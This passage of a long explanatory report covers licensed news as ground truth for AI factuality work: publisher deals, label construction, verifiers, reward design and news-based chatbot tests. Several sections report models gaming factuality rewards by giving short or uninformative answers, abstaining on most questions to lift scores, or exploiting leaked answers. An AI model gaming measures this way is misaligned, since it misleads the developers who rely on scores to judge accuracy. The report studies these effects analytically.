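# Licensed journalism as a source of ground truth for training and testing the factual accuracy of AI models

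## What do AI companies license from publishers, and what would it mean to treat it as ground truth?

Licensed journalism is news reporting that a publisher lets an AI developer use under contract, usually for money. The trade took shape in 2023, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, signed an agreement with the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and others have since signed their own agreements, and hundreds of publications now take part. Developers say they license news to train language models and to give chatbots material for answering questions about current events.

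Developers could also use news archives as a source of checked facts. They need such facts in bulk because they can correct a model in training, or grade it in a test, only against answers that someone has accepted as right. Reporters and editors check facts for a living, so a news archive seems to hold many such answers. But an archive can be useful as training text without being a reliable source of answers, and the contracts signed so far bear on these two uses differently.

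### Ground truth, labels and an article with a slip in it

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of answers that researchers treat as correct when they train or score a model. An answer counts as ground truth because someone included it, even if it is wrong. A reference label is one item of ground truth, made up of a question or claim and its accepted answer or verdict. Factuality means that a statement matches the world, while faithfulness means that it matches a given source text, which may itself be wrong.

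An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. Press Gazette, a British publication about the news industry, keeps a running list of deals between publishers and AI companies. Its entry on the 2025 agreement between The New York Times and Amazon repeats a Wall Street Journal figure of $20m to $25m a year, "or nearly $1m of total NYT revenue for 2024". The writer presumably meant 1%, since even the lower figure is $20m. A chatbot that relied on the entry could repeat the error and tell a user that the deal brings in nearly $1m.

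Suppose a developer turns the same sentence into a reference label, with "nearly $1m" as the accepted answer. The test would then mark a model right for repeating the error and wrong for answering "about 1%". A test directly measures the agreement rate, the share of a model's answers that match the labels. This is certain to equal accuracy only if all the labels are correct. Where each question has one right answer, the agreement rate can differ from accuracy by at most the label error rate, the share of labels that are false.

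### Four uses of one article

A developer could use the sentence about the Times and Amazon in four ways, and its error would cause a different problem in each.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model. The model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to better predict each next word. It is trained to predict the words of the sentence just as it would those of a novel or a forum post, and nothing marks the sentence as true. One wrong sentence usually has little effect at this stage, because the model also trains on other articles that give the figure as 1%.

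In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches an index of articles when a user asks about the deal and places the best matches in the model's input. The model writes its reply from them, ideally with a link. Its weights don't change. The article's error reaches anyone who asks until the publisher fixes the page and the index picks up the new version. Retrieval can directly improve faithfulness to the article, but it improves factuality only to the extent that the article is correct.

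A developer could also use the sentence as a label in reinforcement learning, a form of training that scores the model's answers with a number, called the reward, and adjusts the model to increase it. A verifier, either a person or another model, compares each answer with the label, and the reward depends on the result. The slip is more harmful here than in pretraining because the process rewards the false answer instead of the true one.

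The last use is scoring, which compares the model's answer with a label, as reinforcement learning does, but does not change the weights. A false label misleads people who use the score to choose a model. If the article was in the model's pretraining data, a right answer may show only that the model remembers it, so a developer who wants to test with an archive has a reason to keep part of it out of training.

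Publishers can license each of these uses separately. Le Monde's March 2024 agreement with OpenAI let ChatGPT summarise its articles and let the articles contribute to training. Its May 2025 agreement with Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, allowed answers with links but excluded training, as Press Gazette records. Publishers have a practical reason to treat training separately, because they can switch off a feed when a contract ends but cannot easily take back what a model has learned. The picture library Shutterstock separated research from commercial use when it gave the video company Synthesia a licence for experiments only, which the companies may later extend into a commercial one.

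A publisher paid each time its articles help answer a user would earn nothing when they serve as training labels, unless the contract provided for it. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* quotes Neil Vogel, the head of the magazine publisher People Inc., on the difference between an "all you can eat" lump sum from OpenAI and an "a la carte" arrangement with Microsoft, which pays each time its products use an article. Payment of the second kind counts articles used to answer users, but a training run can consult a label thousands of times without any user seeing it.

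A label arguably doesn't need a licence. When the broadcaster CNN sued Perplexity for copyright infringement in May 2026, a Perplexity spokesperson replied, "You can't copyright facts." The figure 1% is a fact, and a label that records it uses none of the article's wording. But this argument applies less well to the process of making the label. A person or program has to obtain and process the whole article, often from behind a paywall, to extract the figure, and a contract can prohibit uses that copyright law would allow.

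### What the deals supply

OpenAI's July 2023 agreement with the AP is the closest to a plain archive licence. *ChatGPT creator OpenAI signs deal with AP to license news stories* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that it covers part of the AP's text archive, going back to 1985, and that the AP can use OpenAI's technology and expertise in return. Neither organisation disclosed the financial terms. *OpenAI Licenses News Archives*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the rights were non-exclusive, lasted two years and allowed training, but did not specifically allow OpenAI to summarise the stories or link to them. Nick Diakopoulos, a Northwestern University professor whom O'Brien interviewed, saw the deal partly as a hedge, because a licence guarantees access to the material if the courts rule against training on unlicensed text. To the extent that this was OpenAI's motive,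 the deal is weak evidence of how highly it rated the archive's accuracy.

In December 2023, Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico, Business Insider, Bild and Welt, agreed to let OpenAI use its articles both in ChatGPT's answers and to train models. OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give users summaries of the articles, including paywalled ones. Confino (2023), in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI agrees to pay German media giant Axel Springer*, noted that the AP agreement did not provide for such summaries in ChatGPT. Bloomberg put the price at "tens of millions of euros". The Financial Times licensed its current news and archive to OpenAI in April 2024, and Press Gazette thought the deal likely covered both live answers and training. TIME made a deal two months later, and OpenAI's *Strategic Content Partnership with TIME* describes access to 101 years of the magazine.

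The News Corp agreement of May 2024 has the highest reported price of OpenAI's news deals. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that it could be worth more than $250m over five years; the companies would not discuss its length or value, according to an AP story carried by Newsday. For comparison, Press Gazette cites reports that OpenAI was offering publishers between $1m and $5m a year in 2024, and puts a later agreement between News Corp and Meta at up to $50m a year. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) describes access to current and archived content from the group's main newspapers, with permission to display it in answers and "to enhance its products". NBC Bay Area read that last phrase as "likely" meaning training. The phrase is loose enough to cover making labels too, and outsiders can't tell whether the contract is more specific.

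Starting in 2025, several new agreements provided current news for answering questions and either left out training or ruled it out. In January 2025, the AP agreed to supply Google with a feed of real-time information for its Gemini chatbot. Digiday pointed out that The Washington Post's April agreement with OpenAI did not mention training. The New York Times's agreement with Amazon a month later did include it.

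The French AI company Mistral has a deal with the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) whose terms are clearer than most. According to AFP's own report, carried by IBTimes Australia, the archive holds about 38 million articles going back to 1983, and 2,300 more arrive each day in six languages. The deal lets Mistral's chatbot draw on all of this for its answers but bars Mistral from training its models on it. Mistral's founder, Arthur Mensch, described the content as a module that "can be disconnected" when the contract expires. An archive of that size would be an obvious source of ground-truth labels, but using it to set a reward would presumably break the ban, since a reward changes the model's weights. Using it to score a finished model might not.

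Apple's November 2026 agreements cover more publishers than most such deals. Apple announced that Siri AI, its rebuilt voice assistant, would use "past and real-time reporting" from the AP, the BBC, CNN, The Guardian, Newsmax, The Washington Post and others in its answers. The announcement doesn't mention training. In August, MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content to Power Siri* (2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, had reported that Apple was discussing a nine-figure budget and that its earlier deals did include training rights. Two people familiar with the deals told The Information that Apple pays publishers from a pool of money according to how much it uses their content (*Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool*).

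An AI model with access to an article does not necessarily base its answer on it. *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers* (Scire, 2026) describes a test of Siri AI on the day of Apple's announcement, with questions about the day's news, the weekend's news and the news around Boston. The answers were reasonable, but the links were poor. The assistant named five top stories for the day and linked to only two pages, one of them a roundup on the site DailyAI. It linked to no coverage of what it identified as the weekend's three biggest stories. Three questions to a product still in beta are a thin sample, but they show how hard it can be to trace an answer back to the reporting that a developer has paid for.

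Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the last of the large American developers to pay a news publisher. As late as August 2026, media executives said it considered its use of publishers' content fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Then, on 4 November, the trade magazine Adweek reported a deal with the AP, citing two people familiar with it. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) summarises the report, describing a deal for election-night polling data, which Claude credited to the AP. According to this summary, Adweek did not say that the deal included race calls, election results or the AP's archive. The price and duration are unknown. *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, describes the data as election results. The two summaries conflict, so a model that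 relied on one would be marked wrong if the test label were based on the other.

### What developers say about accuracy

Developers publicly connect licensed news with accuracy. In a 2023 statement reproduced in MediaPost's *Associated Press and OpenAI Collaborate On Generative AI*, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, praised the AP's "high-quality, factual text archive" and said he expected it to improve the "capabilities and usefulness" of OpenAI's systems. But "factual" here is a compliment to a business partner, and it doesn't show how often AP stories are right, much less that anyone has decided to grade a model by them.

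Mistral AI's *Purr-fectly informed* (2025) promises "enhanced factuality" from AFP's wire stories, saying they will give the chatbot's responses a reliable and current basis. Basing responses on those stories ensures only that they are faithful to AFP. Apple likewise expects its partnerships to make Siri AI's responses "even more timely and accurate". Neither company published a measurement with its announcement, such as the share of correct answers with and without the licensed articles, so the claims remain plausible expectations about retrieval.

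Some publishers have also agreed to advise OpenAI. News Corp agreed to share "journalistic expertise", and TIME agreed to give feedback on how OpenAI's products deliver journalism. Editors who comment on a chatbot's answers are doing something close to a verifier's work, but the published terms don't provide for using their comments as labels or rewards.

Developers might disclose such a use under California's Assembly Bill 2013, which has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026. The summary must include the types, labels and counts in the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted documents in response, and OpenAI's is a short summary that touches on each of the law's 12 categories, according to Goodwin (2026). PYMNTS compared the two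 documents and found that neither verifies the licensing status of specific content, so they are of little use for finding out how any one newspaper's archive was used.

In the announcements of the News Corp, AFP and Apple agreements, and in press accounts of the AP's deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, no developer has said that it uses a licensed archive as reference labels to set a reward or score a test. Treating licensed journalism as ground truth is therefore a proposal, or an inference from what the archives contain and what developers need. Developers may still be doing it under terms that aren't public. Reuters, for example, has said that the terms of its AI deals "remain confidential".

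### What an archive holds besides articles

For labelling, an article's metadata can matter as much as its text. Scire's piece on Apple has the usual metadata: her byline, the topic tag "Siri AI", and the publication time, recorded to the second (2:36 p.m. New York time on 30 November 2026). A labeller can use that time as a first estimate of the as-of date, the date for which a label is meant to hold. Test designers can also use it to select only articles published after a model's training ended.

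A second time stamp records the last modification. On Scire's page the two times are identical. IT之家 published its article on Anthropic late on the evening of 5 November and changed it the next morning, but the page doesn't show what changed, which could be anything from a comma to the central fact. To find out, a labeller needs the earlier version, which the publisher's system may keep but the public page usually lacks.

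Correction notices are more informative. Below the AP story on News Corp, Newsday's page has a note that the text now makes clear that the deal includes the Australian Daily Telegraph, not the British one. This is somewhat useful to a labeller because it identifies a point on which the first version could mislead and gives the settled answer. But the notice has no date and does not reproduce the original wording, so a labeller cannot tell from it how long the unclear version stood or exactly what a model trained on that version would have learned.

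Topic tags let a developer sort labels by subject, so that a test isn't mostly about politics or football. Bylines help show whether two reports are independent. O'Brien's story on the AP and OpenAI also ran under the AP's name on the website of PBS, the American public broadcaster, so a program that treated the AP and PBS as two sources for the same claim would count one reporter twice.

How much of this a developer receives under a licence is mostly unknown. OpenAI and News Corp announced a deal for access to "current and archived content", and the AP licensed part of its "text archive". Neither phrase makes clear whether the licence includes earlier versions of articles and records of corrections.

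## How is a news article turned into labels for training and testing?

A news article mixes facts, plans, quotations and background, whereas a label needs a single statement or question, an accepted answer and a date. People can convert articles into labels by hand, but for hundreds of thousands of articles, developers use language models for nearly all of the work, which can introduce mistakes that the reporter didn't make.

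### One wire story, step by step

Suppose a news agency published this invented story on Wednesday 11 March 2026:

> The Halvern city council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to close the Eastgate coal plant by the end of 2028. Mayor Ines Dorrell said the closure would cut the city's carbon emissions by a third. The plant opened in 1974 and employs 340 people. It is the last coal plant in the province. The council will choose a replacement supplier in June.

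A developer begins by choosing articles. This one is a good candidate because it reports a definite event with names and numbers, while an opinion column about the plant would yield far fewer checkable statements. Agency stories run on many websites, so the developer also removes duplicates. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) drew their articles from Common Crawl's news collection, a free archive that stores news pages in fixed monthly snapshots. They avoided search engines because a page found that way may have changed since its publication date. Reuters and the AP had blocked the crawler, so the collection lacked their articles, which a licence would provide.

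A language model then splits the story into atomic claims. The opening sentence contains three: the council voted to close the plant by the end of 2028, the vote was 7–4, and it took place on Tuesday. The whole story yields eight. Splitting too finely produces claims such as "the council voted", which is true but tests almost nothing. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) keeps a claim only if it stands alone, is specific enough to check, makes one assertion and preserves the meaning of its source.

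Most of the Halvern claims can't yet be judged on their own. Checking "the plant employs 340 people" requires knowing which plant, so the labeller replaces pronouns and vague references with names. The labeller also uses the publication date to change "Tuesday" to 10 March 2026 and "June" to June 2026. "The province" is harder, because the story never names it. A model might fill the gap from memory and get it wrong. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rewrite sentences from news summaries and forbade it to fill gaps this way. An annotator judged 204 of 206 rewritten sentences accurate. The labeller should drop the Halvern claim about the province unless the metadata supplies the name.

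The next step separates the agency's own claims from those it attributes to others. The agency vouches for the vote and for the fact that Dorrell predicted a cut in emissions, but not for the prediction itself, so the label has to keep the words "Dorrell said". Without them, the model would have to state a politician's forecast as fact to earn its reward.

The labeller can now write questions ("By what margin did the council vote?") or true/false statements. A true/false test needs false items too, since otherwise a model that always answered "true" would get full marks. Labellers usually make false items by altering a detail in a true claim. They then give each item a verdict and an as-of date. The date is needed because some facts, such as the number of employees, change over time.

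| Statement | Label | As-of date |
|---|---|---|
| The Halvern city council voted 7–4 on 10 March 2026 to close the Eastgate coal plant. | True | 10 March 2026 |
| Halvern's mayor, Ines Dorrell, said that closing the Eastgate coal plant would cut the city's carbon emissions by a third. | True | 11 March 2026 |
| The Eastgate coal plant in Halvern employs 430 people. | False | 11 March 2026 |
| The Halvern city council plans to choose a replacement supplier for the Eastgate coal plant in June 2026. | True | 11 March 2026 |
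| Under the Halvern city council's vote of 10 March 2026, the Eastgate coal plant must close by the end of 2030. | False | 10 March 2026 |

The last label is wrong. The labelling model changed 2028 to 2030 and labelled the result false, but a plant that must close by the end of 2028 must also close by the end of 2030. A model that reasons correctly will answer "true" and be marked wrong. The story contains no error, so no correction notice would expose the problem. Changing the year to 2026 would have made the statement false. A second model that compared each finished item with the story might have caught the mistake, but only if it reasoned about the deadline instead of looking for a matching year.

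Finally, the developer holds some items back for testing. The Halvern items should all go in either the training set or the test set, since a model trained on one of them may do better on the others. Chandak and colleagues went further and used different outlets for training, tuning and the final test, so that a model could not score well just by learning the habits of particular newsrooms.

### How verifiers score a whole answer

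The Halvern labels work well for short answers, but a chatbot asked to explain the council's decision may write three paragraphs, which no single label covers. Researchers therefore split the chatbot's answer into claims using the same procedure and have a verifier check each claim against evidence.

Three methods established this approach. FActScore (2023) split biographies into atomic facts and measured the share that its evidence supported. SAFE (2024) extended the idea to other subjects and searched Google for evidence. It also added steps to rewrite vague references and discard irrelevant claims. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that a source could verify. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), FActScore and SAFE tried to check every claim, whether or not it was checkable. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) explains that VeriScore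 also considers neighbouring sentences during extraction, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step.

More recent verifiers are designed to avoid errors caused by splitting. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence as its unit. A model identifies the people, places and things in the sentence and links any two that it connects with a checkable fact. If the links form one compact network, the verifier judges the sentence as a whole. If the network is stretched out or in separate pieces, the verifier judges each link, and one refuted link is enough to refute the sentence. If the evidence doesn't settle a link, the verifier writes a fuller claim and searches again. It has the original sentence at every step, so it can take account of words such as "not" and "according to". Wang and colleagues tested the method with five underlying models and report the best average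 result among the systems they compared.

The choice of evidence can matter as much as how the text is split into claims. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, argue that when a verifier uses only one source, true claims missing from that source look unsupported. Their system consults the article, Wikipedia and the open web, and has two models from different companies judge each claim. A verifier that relied on one publisher's licensed archive would have the weakness they describe, however accurate the archive was.

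### Why precision alone rewards saying little

The usual score for a long answer is factual precision:

**P = S / T**

Here T is the number of claims in the answer and S is the number that the evidence supports. Suppose a user asks what happened in Halvern. One chatbot says only that the council voted to close the plant, and it scores 100% because its single claim is supported. Another makes ten claims, eight of them supported, and scores 80%, although its user learns much more. Training on precision alone would favour the short reply, as well as safe generalities such as "coal plants produce carbon dioxide".

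A refusal makes no claims, so the formula gives 0/0 and the designer has to pick a value. Amatya and colleagues gave long answers without claims a score of zero. Some other measures leave refusals out of the calculation, so a model can raise its score by declining hard questions. Amatya and colleagues found that one published model abstained on most questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and that its score rose largely because the measure ignored the refusals.

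Scoring coverage as well fixes this problem. A common method sets a target of K supported claims and defines recall as S/K, capped at 1. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. With K set to 8, the one-claim reply about Halvern has a recall of 12.5% and an F1 of 22%, while the ten-claim reply has a recall of 100% and an F1 of 89%.

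The weak point is the choice of K, the number of claims expected in a complete answer. Researchers often use the median number of claims that models produce on a given test. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) calls this choice "semi-arbitrary" and reports the plain count of supported claims instead. The list of claims in a news article could provide a better, more concrete standard of completeness. The reward in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a similar approach, with separate terms for how much of a checklist of verified knowledge an answer covers and how accurately it does so.

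Coverage does not measure whether an answer is relevant. In early experiments at Meta, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was and got a precise, detailed answer that was mostly irrelevant to the question. The answer identified him as an immigration attorney, stated that details were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

### Three ways to train on the verdicts

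Fine-tuning is the simplest way to use a verifier's verdicts. The developer has a model write several answers to each question, picks the one with the highest precision, and trains the model to reproduce it. Preference training uses pairs of answers and pushes the model towards the more factual one in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the verifier checks new answers against retrieved text throughout training, and the model shifts towards answers that score above the average for their question.

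Chen and colleagues at Meta compared all three on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They used about 7,000 questions written by another model and scored the answers with VeriScore, using Google Search for evidence. The original VeriScore took around two minutes per answer, too slow for reinforcement learning, so they rebuilt it to take less than five seconds. For preference training they chose pairs of similar length, because the more factual answer is often the shorter one and the model would otherwise learn to be brief. The results are averages over six tests. The win rate is how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

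| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Preference training came within a fraction of a point of reinforcement learning on precision, but produced answers that the judge liked much less. The difference comes partly from the reward, which in its general form is

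**S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μB**

where B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ set the weight of detail and of overall quality. The "+ 1" prevents division by zero, but it also gives longer answers an advantage, as Amatya and colleagues point out. The one-claim reply about Halvern would earn 1/2 from this term and the ten-claim reply 8/11, or about 0.73.

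That may be why the model didn't shorten its answers when Chen and colleagues removed the other two terms. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer, but the win rate was only 43.5% because some of the added facts had little to do with the question. Adding the reward for detail raised precision to 74.5% and lowered the win rate to 36.9%. This model would have looked like the best one if judged only on the factuality measures.

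*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a different reward, which gives no partial credit. For each training question, the team cached up to ten web pages and had a verifier compare the whole answer with the most relevant passages. The answer earned 1 if the verifier found no contradictions and 0 otherwise. Training an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a Chinese open model, with this reward reduced the share of false claims in its long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. A reward based on VeriScore reduced it to 40.6%, but also greatly lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. The all-or-nothing reward left that score nearly unchanged. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses both rewards as standard baselines.

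The model trained on the all-or-nothing reward mostly learned to leave out incorrect claims. Its biographies averaged 13.6 claims, down from 30.0 before training, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%. This selectivity depended on a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With a weaker penalty, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers that contained nothing for the verifier to contradict.

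When news is used as the evidence, a reward that penalises only contradictions does not penalise false claims about things the articles don't mention. If a chatbot invented the claim that a Danish pension fund owned the Eastgate plant, it would earn full reward, because nothing in the Halvern story contradicts it. A reward that requires support would reject the claim, but it would also reject true statements that the archive doesn't contain.

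Designers can also directly set the reward for declining to answer. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues examined, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1. This exceeds 1 only if p is above two-thirds, so on this part of the reward, a model with a 60% chance of being right scores higher on average by declining.

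It is less clear how well these methods work outside the laboratories that proposed them. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five, including KnowRL and Meta's method, and could not fully reproduce any. When they trained the same base model with each method and compared the results on four common tests, they found no significant improvement, apart from two cases on long answers. They ran Meta's method for only a tenth of the original training, so its weak result does not refute the published gains. More generally, they found that changing the evidence source, the value of K or the judge model affected the scores more than any of the training methods did. They attribute this partly to the lack of ground truth for the questions. This is a fair argument for fixed reference labels, which an archive could supply, provided the labels are good.

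Neither Chen group used news as its reference. Both took evidence from general web searches, which may have included news pages alongside everything else.

### Training forecasters on later news

Forecasting research uses news as the reference. Researchers ask a model to predict an event that happened after its training data ended, then reward the prediction according to what newspapers later reported. To do this, Chandak and colleagues started with 248,321 articles that Forbes, CNN, the Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times had published between June 2023 and April 2025. A language model wrote three questions for each article, each with a short answer copied word for word from the text. A question in the same format, taken from a Guardian live blog, asked who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025; the answer was Yulia Svyrydenko.

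A second model rejected 60% of the 744,963 candidate questions, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. After choosing the best question from each article, the researchers found that over 40% of the remaining questions revealed the answer in their wording or background notes. They had the model rewrite these and discarded any that still revealed the answer. They also removed questions with numerical answers and those about events before 2024, which left 52,183, or 7% of the candidates.

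The filtering made a large difference. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the leaked answer. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions gave better results than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed. To check the final labels, the researchers gave another model each question with its source article, and its answers matched 95% of the labels. This suggests that the labels are faithful to the articles, but it doesn't show that the labels are true.

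Newspapers sometimes report an event days or weeks late, so a question that looks like a forecast on the publication date may concern something already known. For training, the researchers used the publication date or an earlier date proposed by the model. For the final test, they had a model with web search find the earliest date on which the answer was known, then reviewed the questions by hand. 302 of the initial 1,000 questions remained.

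The reward combined accuracy with a form of the Brier score, which measures whether stated confidence is justified. A correct answer given with confidence q scored 1 + 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one scored −q². The extra 1 for accuracy discouraged evasion, reducing how often the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence from about 40% of the time to about 4%.

The trained 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model many times its size. The same training raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by about 25 percentage points. The test questions came from five outlets not used for training, so the models had learned something more general than the style of one newsroom. *AlphaBet* (2026) repeats the method with newer articles for a comparison. It uses 52,183 questions with outcomes between August 2025 and February 2026, and separate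 outlets for choosing the best version of the model.

Other forecasting work gives the model news to read. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training on about 100,000 true/false questions, each accompanied by articles from before the prediction date. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search for its own evidence but took the outcomes of more than 2,100 questions from Polymarket, a betting site. Their model's calibration improved by 30–40%. A betting market has to settle every question to pay out, so each question gets a definite answer and a date. However, betting markets cover only the events that people want to bet on, while newspapers cover thousands of others.

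### Two studies that check models against news

The browser study by Xia and colleagues measures faithfulness. They collected 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets and had the AI assistants in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet summarise each one. A model split the 41,331 summaries into sentences and compared each sentence with the article. In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, at 88.3%, and Chrome the lowest, at 76.6%.

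Many of the unsupported sentences were probably true. The researchers read a sample and found that the assistants often added background information, which tended to be accurate and would have earned credit on a factuality test.

Xia and colleagues compared the verifier's verdicts with human labels on 880 sentences and found 94% agreement. Two people had independently labelled 269 of these sentences and agreed on 87%. They resolved their disagreements, and one of them labelled the rest alone. The 94% therefore largely measures agreement with one person's labels, and a second careful reader might have labelled some of the sentences differently. The 6% disagreement is also considerable compared with the 17% of sentences that the verifier marked as unsupported. It may be tolerable when averaging over 41,331 summaries, but a reward depends on individual verdicts, and systematic errors in them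 could teach the model being trained the wrong thing.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetune Once*, measured factuality, because their models had to judge statements without seeing an article. They wanted to teach a model new material without making it forget what it already knew, so they needed facts too recent for it to have seen. They collected headlines from after December 2024 on politics, economics and culture, and had a language model turn them into 30,613 true/false items, 28,613 for training and 2,000 for testing.

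Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 31%, while random guessing would score about 50%. Tang and colleagues took the low score as a sign of limited ability to verify facts, but a lack of knowledge alone cannot explain a score below chance. The model may have labeled unfamiliar events false, or given replies that the scoring program could not read. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score to 79% but ruined its performance on general tests. Tang and colleagues' method raised the score to 81% and preserved much more of the model's general ability.

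Training on one set of headlines should not reveal the outcome of unrelated events in another, so the gain does not necessarily show that the model had learned the news. Some of the gain could come from learning the answer format or the labelling model's typical wording of false statements. Some could come from overlap between the sets, since the labelling model wrote three questions per headline, and Tang and colleagues do not report keeping questions from the same headline in the same set. They also describe no human check of the labels, so an item like the one about Halvern's 2030 deadline could have gone into either set unnoticed.

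## What have tests built on journalism found about AI models?

Few published tests of chatbots on the news take the correct answers from an archive. In most, journalists or fact-checkers judge what the chatbot wrote, and their judgment serves as the ground truth. The results depend heavily on who the judges are, what rules they follow and which questions they choose.

### Broadcasters' journalists rate whole answers

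One of the largest tests came from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each chatbot to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the chatbot had added opinions of its own. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%.

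Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, while the other three assistants had one in 30–37%. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34% instead of 45%. Most of Gemini's problems were with sourcing. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment as evidence and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information.

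The journalists rated answers against criteria instead of a fixed accepted answer, so the test could include questions such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Excluding sourcing problems, they found significant issues in 40% of answers to that question and 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which had a definite value that kept changing. They found significant issues even in 9% of answers, or about eight out of 90, on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

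Developers have since replaced the models that produced these results. Answers were already improving when the study was done. In the BBC's own ratings, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. Sourcing remains a weakness in at least some products. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a recent paper from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. This figure and the EBU's don't show a trend, because this one is a share of claims and the EBU's is a share of whole answers.

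### Multiple-choice questions from the day's BBC news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) came much closer to using an archive as ground truth in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, they had Gemini 3 Flash write multiple-choice questions from that day's articles on six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question had five options, one of which was the accepted answer from the article. Six chatbots with web search answered all 2,100 questions, and a program scored their answers.

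Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the questions, scored highest at 95.6%. Grok 4 scored 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Suzgun and colleagues warn against reading much into the narrow lead of the model that wrote the test. On one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% with answer options to about 71% without them, although the ranking of the models stayed the same.

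Some answers were marked wrong because they differed from the BBC's account, which lowers the agreement rate without showing that the chatbot said anything untrue. Suzgun and colleagues had three models classify the 1,497 errors, and in a third of them the chatbot had found a relevant source that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant mariners as 7%, while English-language shipping reports gave 10–12%. Chatbots that relied on those reports were marked wrong, though the figures differed in scope and date and could both be true.

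In a few cases the label was doubtful. One article rounded the length of the India–Bangladesh border to 2,500 miles. The usual figure of 4,096 km pointed to a different option, so a chatbot that chose that option was marked wrong. Another article said "less than C$5m", but the label was "C$5m". The team corrected four clearly defective labels and left the ambiguous ones as written. They judged that such cases had a limited but "not negligible" effect on the scores, and planned a closer audit.

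Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC in this test but gave the BBC's answer nine times out of ten. The BBC restricts AI crawlers, so some chatbots probably got the facts from other outlets. This affects what a licence is worth, because a tester needs the article to write the question, but a chatbot can often answer it from another outlet's reporting.

Detailed articles also let researchers test whether chatbots notice a changed detail in a question. The BBC had reported an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. Suzgun and colleagues asked for the figure "according to the Heritage Foundation". The correct choice was "Insufficient information to answer", but a chatbot that overlooked the changed source would choose 53%. GPT-5 answered 19% of 100 altered questions correctly,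 compared with 88% of ordinary questions. Grok 4 did best on the altered questions, with 70% correct.

### NewsBench and its AI judges

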